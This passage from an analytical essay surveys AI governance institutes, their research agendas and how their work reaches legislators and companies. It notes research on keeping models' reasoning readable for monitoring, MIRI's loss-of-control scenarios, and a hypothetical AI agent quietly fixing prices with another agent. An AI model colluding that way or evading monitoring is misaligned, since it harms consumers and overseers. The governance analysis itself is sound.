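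Fewer people have an obvious use for answers to the questions that became less prominent. A regulator who must enforce a law next year will want to know what an audit should include, and is less likely to ask which values different cultures could agree on. Ideal governance was already the least developed cluster in 2018, and demand from governments gave GovAI little reason to expand it.

Other institutes may still study subjects that GovAI drops, however. Dafoe's agenda was for everyone who might study AI governance, while GovAI had 17 researchers and could leave some subjects to others. GovAI also plans to study military AI and the automation of AI research in 2026, which would return it to some of Dafoe's themes.

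GovAI researchers also kept writing lists of questions. In 2024 some of them helped write *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which GovAI described as an incomplete catalogue. It covered only the technical analysis and tools that support governance.

### From a test result to an estimate of deaths

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a trial finds that 10% more science graduates can make a virus with a model's help. The company still doesn't know how much more likely an epidemic has become, because few people who could start one would want to.

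*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) proposed a way to estimate this. Luca Righetti, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before starting GovAI's threat modelling team, considered only attacks in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. AI would probably make less difference to better-resourced groups and expert individuals, who can plausibly do this already. The paper focuses on epidemics because they could kill many more people than other biological attacks. By one count it cites, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019.

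The main scenario assumes an AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. Righetti assumes that nobody has added safeguards to prevent this.

The model multiplies six estimates:

1. how many people have the relevant education and enough money
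2. what share of them could make the virus
3. what share the authorities would catch or stop
4. what share would try in a given year
5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
6. how many people the epidemic would kill

Some of Righetti's central estimates are below. "Graduates" are people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
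|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory-based PhD who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Graduates who could make it | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could make it | 0.1% | 1% |
| Total who could engineer viruses | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such an epidemic each year | 0.15% | about 1.0% |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

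The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because few of the newly capable people are biologists with PhDs. Righetti estimated that the others are much less likely to try. If 20% of attacks become epidemics, the estimates imply roughly one attack every 130 years without the AI system and one every 20 years with it.

"Expected deaths" are an average over all the ways a year could turn out. In nearly every year nobody would die from such an attack, but one that started an epidemic could kill millions. The AI system adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti valued at about $100 billion.

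These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the top of the range without it is higher than the central estimate with it. The evidence is weakest on how many people become radicalised enough to try and on whether the virus they made would work. Because the model multiplies its inputs, someone who thinks Righetti overestimated the number of attempts by a factor of ten would reduce the 12,000 extra deaths to 1,200.

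Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. With the AI system, their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The six experts alone estimated a smaller effect, with median expected deaths rising from 5,000 to 7,000. The general agreement is reassuring, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis, which may have influenced their estimates.

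Even so, the model is useful because it shows where people disagree. Barnard, for example, expected national security agencies to deal effectively with AI-assisted biological attacks. Righetti's model represents that belief as the share of attackers whom the authorities stop, and anyone can change this number in an online version to see the result. Righetti concluded that a system that passed both tests would need targeted safeguards, which he compared to compulsory seat belts, which made driving safer without banning cars. A company could also use the estimate before building such a system to decide which test results would make it delay a release.

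### Where to build a data centre

The second example, GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by Amelia Michael, has no obvious connection with catastrophe. It compares the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates and in the United States. American cloud companies were increasingly interested in building data centres in the Emirates, and officials might have assumed that lower costs were the reason.

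Michael found that total costs were similar in the United States and the UAE. The United States had cheaper energy, a more hospitable natural environment and a strong data-centre industry. Its main disadvantages were higher construction costs and permitting delays. If the estimates are right, companies must have had other reasons to be interested in the UAE, such as subsidies, expected business opportunities or protection against delays at home.

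Michael called the estimates provisional because public data were scarce and nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the UAE. The calculation also leaves out differences in how long a large data centre must wait for a grid connection, which may be the most important factor. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* argues that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy costs or tax incentives. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value.

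A company that could get power a year earlier in the UAE might therefore make more money there even if its costs were the same. GovAI's comparison is good evidence against a simple cost advantage, but weaker evidence about where a company would make more money.

The question also shows how far GovAI's subjects had spread. Dafoe had wanted to know which countries held the computing power for AI, partly because it affects who leads. A government official could use Michael's findings for a more immediate purpose, such as deciding whether to speed up permits. A donor who cares mainly about catastrophic risk might value the study because a data centre's location affects which government can regulate it. Another might reasonably think the companies could have paid for the study.

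### IAPS and questions about security

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began at Rethink Priorities, which had surveyed experts on intermediate goals. By 2025 IAPS was working towards a few specific ones, including tighter export controls on AI chips.

IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists work on several security problems. Researchers collected evidence that smugglers were taking large numbers of AI chips into China, and assessed how well data centres protect themselves. They proposed "differential access", or shaping who can use powerful AI tools for cybersecurity so that defenders benefit more than attackers. They also asked when companies would need to coordinate to keep models' written reasoning readable, since readable reasoning makes a model easier to monitor.

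In the same review, the executive director, Jenny Marron, raised three questions for 2026:

- How should the federal government, the states and private organisations divide the job of overseeing AI?
- How can anyone govern AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, without clear rules on who is accountable?
- Will growing public concern about jobs and safety change the political debate?

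A lawyer could study the first by comparing how the United States divides responsibility for banks or medicines. The second would also need engineers, because responsibility for a blackout depends on which system failed and who could have prevented it. The third is a political forecast, and it matters because a policy that seemed impossible a year earlier may suddenly gain support. These questions are broad, and staff would still have to turn them into projects.

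IAPS published eight major reports in 2025 and hired ten people. Its review doesn't include a budget or the names of its donors, so comparing its funding with GovAI's is harder than comparing their research topics.

### LawAI and the legislative timetable

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) spent $5.1 million in 2025, and its core staff grew from 20 to 28. In its annual report, LawAI credits foundations and individual donors without naming them. Current policy debates and the need for basic legal analysis both influence its priorities, and it has separate teams for each.

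The US and European teams mainly study existing laws and current proposals. In the United States, one workstream examines which powers regulators already have to collect information and enforce rules, and which new ones they would need. Another covers how to measure computing power in a way that developers can't easily evade. A third covers liability and insurance, including which harms the present rules would handle poorly.

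During the debate over the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, LawAI staff answered questions about parliamentary procedure and federal broadband funding. They could not have listed those questions a year earlier, because nobody had yet written the bill they concerned. The European team worked to a longer schedule. It started a commentary on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with a dozen outside contributors, and began publishing it with the University of Cambridge in early 2026.

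LawAI's third team, Legal Frontiers, works on problems it expects more advanced AI to create. It looks for ideas that people can make progress on now and that would still be useful if AI developed unexpectedly. Its main subject in 2025 was "law-following AI", the proposal that AI agents should refuse to break certain laws even if their users tell them to. Suppose a company's agent could increase sales by quietly fixing prices with a competitor's agent. Existing law might punish the company afterwards if anyone found out, but a law-following agent would not make the deal. Researchers still have to decide which laws it should obey, and what it should do when the law is unclear.

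Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting fellow at LawAI, examined how AI could remove the human limits on a president's power. A president now depends on thousands of officials, some of whom may object, but could give their work to AI instead. This concern is close to Dafoe's fear of lasting totalitarianism. GovAI had no workstream on the subject in 2025.

LawAI's emphasis on "radical optionality" for 2026 responds to a dilemma for governments, which may block useful technology if they regulate early or lose control if they wait. They can instead prepare to act later, for example by planning how to bring technical experts into government during a crisis. IAPS and LawAI both worked on such a plan in 2025. This approach appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, but preparation helps only if someone notices the danger in time and is willing to act.

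LawAI also published eight subjects it might take up later, including the regulation of AI systems that a government develops itself, rules for models that companies use internally before release, and ways to close legal loopholes quickly. It urged other scholars to start on these without waiting for it. An institute with a yearly plan can therefore still use a list of open questions to pass on work that its own staff have no time for.

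### MIRI's four scenarios

In May 2025 two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an agenda with a different design. MIRI had shifted its focus from technical research towards policy and communications two years earlier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) organised about 400 questions mainly by what the world might do about advanced AI. Its intended readers were the US national security community and other AI governance researchers. It gave the views of MIRI's technical governance team, not necessarily those of the whole institute.

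They described four scenarios. In the first, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and later use it to halt the development of the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades. In the second, the US government runs a national project to develop superhuman AI before its rivals and gain control over AI development worldwide. In the third, private companies continue to develop AI with little government interference, as they do now. In the fourth, countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and the threats keep progress slow.

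Barnett and Scher rated each scenario for four dangers: losing control of AI, its misuse by terrorists and others, war, and "lock-in", such as a permanent global dictatorship. For each scenario, the table gives one of their questions, shortened, and the dangers they rated high.

| Scenario | Sample question | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Which computing power must governments monitor after a halt begins? | None |
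| US national project | How could the project's leaders recognise that their strategy is too dangerous? | Loss of control, war, lock-in |
| Light regulation | How much should governments be able to see of private AI development? | Loss of control, misuse |
| Threats of sabotage | Which methods of sabotage would work, and would they cause further escalation? | War |

They favoured the first scenario and called the other three reckless. They still included questions about making the others less dangerous, because they thought some were fairly likely.

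Scenarios can reveal problems that a list arranged by subject would miss. The fourth scenario depends on companies' security being strong enough to keep models away from terrorists, but weak enough that rival governments can see what a project is doing and interfere with it. Stronger security could remove the threat of interference that was keeping the peace, yet a researcher who studied only security would probably recommend making it as strong as possible.

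The design also helps researchers find questions that are worth answering whatever happens. Barnett and Scher marked the most important questions, which account for about 40% of the projects, and for many of them showed which scenarios they apply to. Trends in the computing power needed for advanced AI matter in all four scenarios. By contrast, a study of how the United States could merge several companies into one project is much less useful if the government never starts one.

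They also labelled questions that were too vague to be projects, that might only be answerable later, or that suited people in government or AI companies. For example, they thought officials should work out how to respond if a country broke an agreement, because most of the relevant expertise is in government. Dafoe's agenda gave general advice on choosing a question but had no such labels.

The list still has a strong point of view. Barnett and Scher explained that they concentrated on a halt because of how likely they thought each scenario was and how much research could reduce the risk in it. An invented example shows how this reasoning works. Suppose that a halt has a 10% chance of happening and that good preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it did. Research on the halt would then be worth

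0.10 × 10 = 1 percentage point.

Suppose that light regulation has a 60% chance, but research could lower the risk by only 1 point in that case. Its value would be

0.60 × 1 = 0.6 points.

Research on the less likely scenario, the halt, is the better choice. But someone who gives the halt a 5% chance would value that research at only 0.5 points and choose the other option. The two people could agree on everything else, including how dangerous AI is.

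Barnett and Scher listed the assumptions that readers were most likely to dispute. They assumed that countries could agree on a long halt and enforce it, that it is very hard to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and that defences will often fail against AI-assisted weapons. A reader who thinks countries could not agree on a halt or enforce it has less reason to study one. If controlling AI's goals is easier than they assumed, the national project may seem less frightening, because Barnett and Scher expected superhuman AI to cause extinction whichever country built it. GovAI's workstreams also rest on assumptions, but readers of its annual report have to infer them.

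A scenario agenda can also make the future look simpler than it will be. Barnett and Scher expected some mixture of the four scenarios, and a government might regulate companies lightly in one area while taking over their work in another. It is also easy to leave out questions that don't depend on how great powers respond to AI. For example, a benefits office's faulty algorithm could harm claimants in any of the four scenarios, so there is no reason to study it in order to compare them. An agenda about extinction leaves out such questions deliberately, but leaving them out of an agenda for the whole field would be a serious fault.

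The choice of readers also narrows the list. Questions about keeping or measuring an American lead make sense to US officials, but a Brazilian or Indian official might first ask what their country would gain from joining a halt. Barnett and Scher did want researchers to study how to share AI's benefits and bring other countries into agreements, but mainly as a way to win support for restrictions.

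Many of their questions were one or two steps away from being well-defined projects, and they expected their team to make progress on only a few. For instance, somebody deciding how to monitor computing power after a halt would first have to choose how much harm the monitoring should prevent, then find out how little computing power could cause that much harm, and repeat the work as developers became more efficient.

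## How the research is meant to reach governments and companies

Barnett and Scher hoped that US security officials would read their questions. GovAI, IAPS and LawAI also want their research to improve decisions in governments and AI companies. A few projects go directly to the people who will use them, such as the survey that Open Philanthropy commissioned for its own use. Most depend on someone outside the field reading a finding, or hearing about it from an adviser, when they can act on it. Researchers have different ideas of how this happens, and those ideas affect what a donor should pay for.

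### Written answers or prepared people

In the September 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe proposed a two-stage model. Research first produces assets, which later help someone make an important decision well. That person might be a head of state, a general, a chief executive or an AI researcher. Assets include technical solutions, a shared understanding of the risks, and advisers whom the decision-maker already trusts.

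Dafoe called the narrowest version of this idea the "product model". A funder who accepts it pays for a written answer to a specific question, much as governments funded research on COVID-19 vaccines because they wanted a vaccine. Dafoe thought researchers helped keep the product model popular. A grant application is more convincing if it promises a concrete result, and researchers' careers depend heavily on what they publish.

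Dafoe preferred a "field-building model". He estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. For example, someone who writes a report on export controls also learns how the chip industry works, meets officials and gains a reputation, and the institute finds out whether a junior colleague is good at the job. The figure is a personal judgement, but a funder who believed it would care less about the question in a proposal and more about who would work on it.

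The main argument for this view is that nobody can foresee the details of an important decision. Dafoe considered the international control of AI one of the field's most important problems, but thought any plan for it written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". Trying to write one would still teach researchers things they could use when the time came.

Dafoe used the history of nuclear weapons as his example. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and so helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have known about, including Soviet spying, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few men. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost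 stopped it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that the field needs experts on many subjects who can adapt what they know and have trusted access to people in power.

The right audience for this research depends on how AI is likely to cause harm. If one company is about to build a machine far more capable than people, researchers should concentrate on that company. If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, much of the harm may have no obvious culprit, as with the urban sprawl that followed the combustion engine. Researchers would then need to reach diplomats, competition regulators and tax officials. Dafoe took both possibilities seriously and wanted the field to be a "Metropolis", with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

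Dafoe still advised that, in practice, it may be best to emphasise good research products. Governments award science grants mainly on the merits of the research, even though they justify the spending by pointing to by-products such as skilled people and new businesses. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell which model an institute follows.

The field-building model is also harder to test. If an institute publishes ten reports and no official acts on any of them, its director can still say that the staff are now better prepared. That may be true, but a donor can only check years later, by asking whether those people took part in important decisions and whether they were useful.

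### How officials use research

The sociologist Carol Weiss wrote about how officials use policy research from the 1970s onwards. Her work helped establish a distinction between direct, conceptual and symbolic uses.

In direct use, a finding changes an official's decision. A regulator might set a legal threshold at the level a study recommends. Conceptual use is slower and changes how officials think about a problem. Officials who have always seen chip smuggling as a job for customs inspectors might come to think that the chips themselves could help prevent it, without remembering where they got the idea. In symbolic use, someone cites research to support a position they already hold. A senator who already favours tighter controls might quote a report to persuade colleagues.

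Weiss thought that direct use of research was fairly uncommon and that research more often changed what officials took for granted. This influence is hard for an institute to demonstrate because it may leave no trace, while a senator looking for support for an existing position will cite a report by name. An institute that counts citations could therefore miss its largest effects and take credit for decisions it did not change.

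### The Nunn-Lugar precedent

Muehlhauser began his account of Open Philanthropy's grants with a success from another field. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 tonnes of nuclear material on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on preventing proliferation, and Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report on what might happen to the arsenal. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

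Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" and the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks. Congress then created a programme to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons and secure the rest. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

The case fits both of Dafoe's models. The foundations got a written product and an expert who could explain it, Carter, who stayed after the briefing to draft a bill with three of the senators' aides. Nunn's testimony suggests conceptual as well as direct use.

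This case is also about as well documented as such cases can be. A senator named the report in public, and an author was present when the drafting began. But Muehlhauser quotes, in a footnote, a later account in which Carter and William Perry say that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. Without the report, the senators might have passed much the same law, or they might have passed a worse one or lost several weeks shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved.

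Muehlhauser used the story only to show that technology governance can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He did not suggest that AI resembles unsecured nuclear weapons or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent, and he admitted that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as effective. Because he picked one of the most impressive examples available, a donor can't use it to estimate how often a foundation's report leads to a law.

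### Tracking chips

IAPS similarly says that the Chip Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, incorporates its research on location verification, which means checking where a chip is after export. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers buy them through other countries.

One method is to send a "ping". A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the message covered at most

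10 × 200 = 2,000 km

there and back, and the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai, which is nearly four times as far away. A slow reply proves less, because a busy network can also cause a delay. The chip also has to keep its identity secure, or another machine could answer for it.

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, would have the Commerce Department require location verification before companies export advanced chips. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed specific methods, including pings through "a trusted, landmark server". But it also allowed regular audits of the buyer's premises, or regular certificates from an American company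 that it still controlled its chips.

The bill's text therefore matches IAPS's subject, but later changes made it uncertain whether anyone will use pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, under which the Commerce Department chooses from about four options, one of which is pings. Rehman, who has no legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a buyer might move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. The department could also take up to a year to impose the requirement.

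The bill and IAPS's research share a subject, but that doesn't show where the drafters found the idea, either. In its annual review, IAPS doesn't identify the provisions it means or the congressional staff who used its research. Other groups also wanted the bill. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, campaigned for pings, and FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies on national security, endorsed the bill.

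The drafters could also get technical advice from the industry. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, discussed the technical questions with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives saying they could of course track chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's trade association had told Congress that the requirements were "potentially infeasible".

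Events also helped the Chip Security Act. The House's select committee on China presented the bill as a response to concerns in its own report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case made the bill more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

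The indictment helps explain the bill's timing, while IAPS's claim is about its contents, so both explanations could be right. A scandal can make Congress want to act even when it has no specific plan, and a lawmaker in a hurry may use whatever proposal is ready. That is a good reason to finish research early, but it also means the same research might have achieved nothing in a quieter year.

The bill has not yet become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), and the vote was 42 to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July, senators planned to add the bill to their version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Banks, who supports the bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the Chip Security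 Act on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Five days later, negotiators released a defence bill that includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip export bills. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. On 9 December the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports.

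Those votes will be weak evidence of what most members think of chip tracking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a law on water projects and another on forests, and a member who opposes chip tracking may vote for the whole package.

### A whistleblower programme and the AI Action Plan

IAPS also links its research to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. IAPS had proposed a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The bill would create one, with incentives and legal protection for people who report violations, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower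 Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

This match is closer than the one for the Chip Security Act, since a whistleblower programme at a particular bureau is much more specific than location verification. But the government already rewards people who report tax evasion and securities fraud, so a Senate aide could have thought of doing the same for chip smuggling without reading anything by IAPS.

IAPS is vaguer about its influence on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It reports that it contributed to the plan and that provisions on location verification and research priorities "reflected" its recommendations. Officials may have taken these ideas from IAPS or may already have had them. To find out, someone would have to check the plan for details that only IAPS had suggested. IAPS also provided rapid analysis when the plan was released and held an expert panel the next day, which may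 have helped people understand the plan but came too late to change it.

### Roles in drafting

Staff of two institutes worked directly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025 and explains how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. GovAI reports that its researcher Markus Anderljung served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the parts on models with systemic risk. According to LawAI, its director, Christoph Winter, gave the European AI Office legal advice on the safety and security chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

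Both accounts come from the men's own employers, but they describe named people in formal roles, and the AI Office could easily contradict them if they were false. That makes them better evidence than a statement that a plan "reflected" somebody's ideas.

However, holding a role shows only that a person had access, not what they did with it. Anderljung might have written an important requirement, defended a colleague's wording or lost most of the arguments. A legal adviser may be most useful for persuading drafters to remove a clause that a court would strike down, which no reader of the final code would see. If Anderljung had declined, the AI Office would presumably have appointed someone else, perhaps with similar opinions, since the field is small. His influence is the difference between the actual code and the one that would have been written with his replacement.

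LawAI's work in California is easier for outsiders to check. A group of experts advising the state on frontier AI released a draft report in 2025. In April, LawAI sent comments on definitions, whistleblower protection, liability and insurance, and recommended substantive changes. The group published its final report in June. LawAI's comments are public, so anyone can compare them with the draft and final reports. If the group made a change that matched an unusual suggestion from LawAI, that would be fairly strong evidence that it used the comments, especially if nobody else had suggested the same thing. LawAI says it was "satisfied with the content" of the final report but does not claim that it caused the changes.

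LawAI says it became a "go-to advisor" on the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Its lawyers concluded that the proposal raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which restricts what the Senate can include in a budget bill. Their memos circulated widely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. No single memo could have changed the result by then, but LawAI may have influenced some senators earlier, while the outcome was still in doubt.

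### Advice to AI companies

GovAI's influence on companies is the hardest for outsiders to examine. In 2025 it prioritised helping frontier AI companies with their safety frameworks. Its researchers gave feedback on the frameworks and independently researched how to design them. GovAI also reports a growing number of requests for expert input from companies and governments.

GovAI's annual report doesn't name the companies or describe any change that one of them made. This may be justified, because a company that shows outsiders an unfinished policy will usually want them to keep it confidential, and it might stop asking for feedback if they announced every correction. GovAI also discussed safety frameworks at a closed reception in Paris under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Such rules help people speak frankly, but they also make it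 almost impossible to trace an idea to its source.

The influence of published research is easier to trace. GovAI researchers have criticised policies that allow a company to weaken its safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model. Anyone can check whether a company's framework contains such a clause and whether a later version drops it. If several companies dropped the clause soon after the criticism, and explained why, GovAI could reasonably claim some of the credit. If they kept it, readers would know that the advice had failed.

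Private advice might still be more effective, because a company is more likely to change a draft before publication than to admit a mistake afterwards. A donor who wants the most influence may therefore prefer different projects from one who wants the most evidence.

### Fellowships and secondments

If Dafoe is right that most of the value lies in people, a list of bills and plans leaves out most of what the institutes achieve. A researcher who joins a government can apply their knowledge to hundreds of small decisions that no think tank hears about. Governments also have few specialists. LawAI put the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is meant to understand the most advanced models, at roughly $10 million, which is less than GovAI spent in 2025.

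Institutes send people into government in several ways, including secondment, in which an employee works temporarily at another organisation and usually returns. GovAI has seconded staff to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and two people to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, where they worked on forecasting. A secondee learns how officials make decisions and can correct a technical mistake before it gets into a policy. Critics object to some donor-funded arrangements of this kind.

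Fellowships reach more people. GovAI's three-month fellows have gone on to the UK AI Security Institute, other think tanks, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of its one-year scholars have moved to Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. GovAI also offers a part-time course, and planned a version for congressional and executive staff in autumn 2026. Much more senior people make similar moves, including Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, according to an interview by 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity.

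GovAI gives two figures for its fellows in 2025. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that 74 people took part in the full-time programme, while the report's pages on talent development list 81. GovAI doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figure may exclude people who didn't attend full-time. The higher figure fits better with GovAI's description of its plan for around 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%, since 100 is 23% more than 81 but 35% more than 74.

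About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety. GovAI doesn't say how many people the figure covers. The figure must come from earlier, smaller groups, because GovAI was writing at the start of 2026, before anyone from the 2025 groups had been out of the programme for a year.

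The figure shows where alumni went, but many of them might have got there anyway. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for each place. IAPS chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants. People chosen from so many applicants are usually already talented, well informed and determined to work in the field.

A fairer test would compare the last people GovAI admitted with the best ones it rejected, since the two groups should be alike in most other ways. Suppose that 60% of the people who only just got in had a job in AI governance a year later, and 45% of those who only just missed. The fellowship would then have made a difference of 15 percentage points. If it had the same effect on everyone, GovAI could claim about

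0.15 × 81 ≈ 12 careers

from the 2025 programme, and not the 49 that the 60% figure seems to imply.

Even this comparison would have flaws. Some of the people GovAI rejected may have joined a fellowship at IAPS or LawAI instead. The comparison would then measure what GovAI adds beyond those alternatives, which is what a donor to GovAI wants to know, but it would understate the value of fellowships in general. A new official might also have taken a post that another good candidate would have filled. That matters less if governments are short of experts, as both GovAI and LawAI believe.

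GovAI recently built its first full database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve selection and career support. If it also tracked rejected applicants, it could compare their careers with those of alumni.

### Showing that a decision would have been different

An institute influences a decision to the extent that the decision would have been different without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Historians have the same problem in judging what influenced Senators Nunn and Lugar, even with the participants' memoirs and more than thirty years of hindsight.

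Credit is harder to assign when several groups want the same thing. Suppose that IAPS, the CAIS Action Fund and FDD Action all persuaded the same lawmaker to support chip tracking. If any one of them could have done it alone, then none made a difference individually, though together they were decisive. If the lawmaker needed to hear from all three, each can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without its help, and a donor who adds up their claims will count one law three times.

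The effects may also be too small to detect. Imagine that an institute's research raises a bill's chance of passing from 50% to 52%. If the law is worth $1 billion to the public, the research is worth

0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million,

which is several times what LawAI spent in 2025. But no one could see a change of two percentage points in the fate of a single bill. To have a good chance of detecting it statistically, a researcher would need nearly 10,000 similar bills with the institute's help and as many without. A donor may therefore be right to fund work whose influence nobody will ever demonstrate, and the same reasoning can excuse work that has no influence at all.

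Institutes also choose subjects that governments are already interested in. GovAI and LawAI both adjust their plans to current policy debates, so a law will often follow their research on the same subject even if no legislator has read the research. The order of events is useful evidence of influence only if the institute took up the idea well before it was popular.

In some cases, an independent interviewer could get better evidence by asking the people who drafted a law where each provision came from, before mentioning any institute. Officials may be polite or forgetful, but they have less reason to exaggerate an institute's importance than its own staff do. A bill's text can also provide evidence. If it repeats a peculiar definition or even a mistake from a report, its drafters almost certainly took it from there.

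Experiments could answer narrower questions. An institute that plans to brief 100 congressional offices could randomly choose which 50 to visit first, then compare what the aides in each group know or which questions their members ask at hearings. This would show whether people learn anything from briefings, as most theories of change in this field assume, but not whether a briefing had changed a law.

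Longview already gives its donors numerical predictions of what a grant will achieve. Institutes could also make predictions. Before a legislature votes or a company revises its safety framework, an institute could write down whom it hopes to persuade, what it wants them to change and what it expects to happen without its work, for a funder to read a year later. The institute might still misjudge what would have happened without its work, but it couldn't choose its goal after seeing the result.

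## Calls for proposals and the growth of funding, 2025 and 2026

Most researchers need funding before they can influence anyone, and in 2025 one way to get it was to answer Coefficient Giving's public call for work on AI governance. Researchers could drop ideas that didn't fit its list of subjects and reword those that nearly did. The funder never saw the dropped ideas, so nobody can tell how many there were.

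One application could also reach many donors. Coefficient Giving told applicants that Good Ventures might fund a strong proposal or, if the applicant agreed to share it, one of more than 20 other philanthropists might. Coefficient Giving's list of subjects therefore helped determine which projects all these donors heard about.

### The six subjects

The table shows what Coefficient Giving wanted under each of its six subjects, with an invented question that would fit.

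| Subject | What Coefficient Giving wanted | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Tools that make rules work better, or technical answers that help someone choose a rule | How can a developer prove how much computing power it used without exposing its data? |
| Policy development | Proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out | Which agency should inspect large data centres? |
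| Frontier company policy | Practices that companies could adopt or governments could require | Which test result should make a company stop training a model? |
| International governance | Workable routes to broad agreements between countries | What could a rival's inspectors see without learning trade secrets? |
| Law | Legal frameworks, good drafting, and work on liability and antitrust | Would competition law stop companies from agreeing to delay a release? |
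| Strategic analysis | Evidence on how AI may develop and cause harm | How soon could AI do most AI research? |

In 2020, Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals it supported, but in this call Coefficient Giving linked to particular policies that it thought might be valuable. It warned that most of them needed more development and debate, so an applicant could propose to work out the details of one, or to show that it was unwise or impossible to carry out.

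Coefficient Giving ruled out work with no major bearing on catastrophic risk and discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims. It referred people seeking money for graduate study or a career change to a separate programme.

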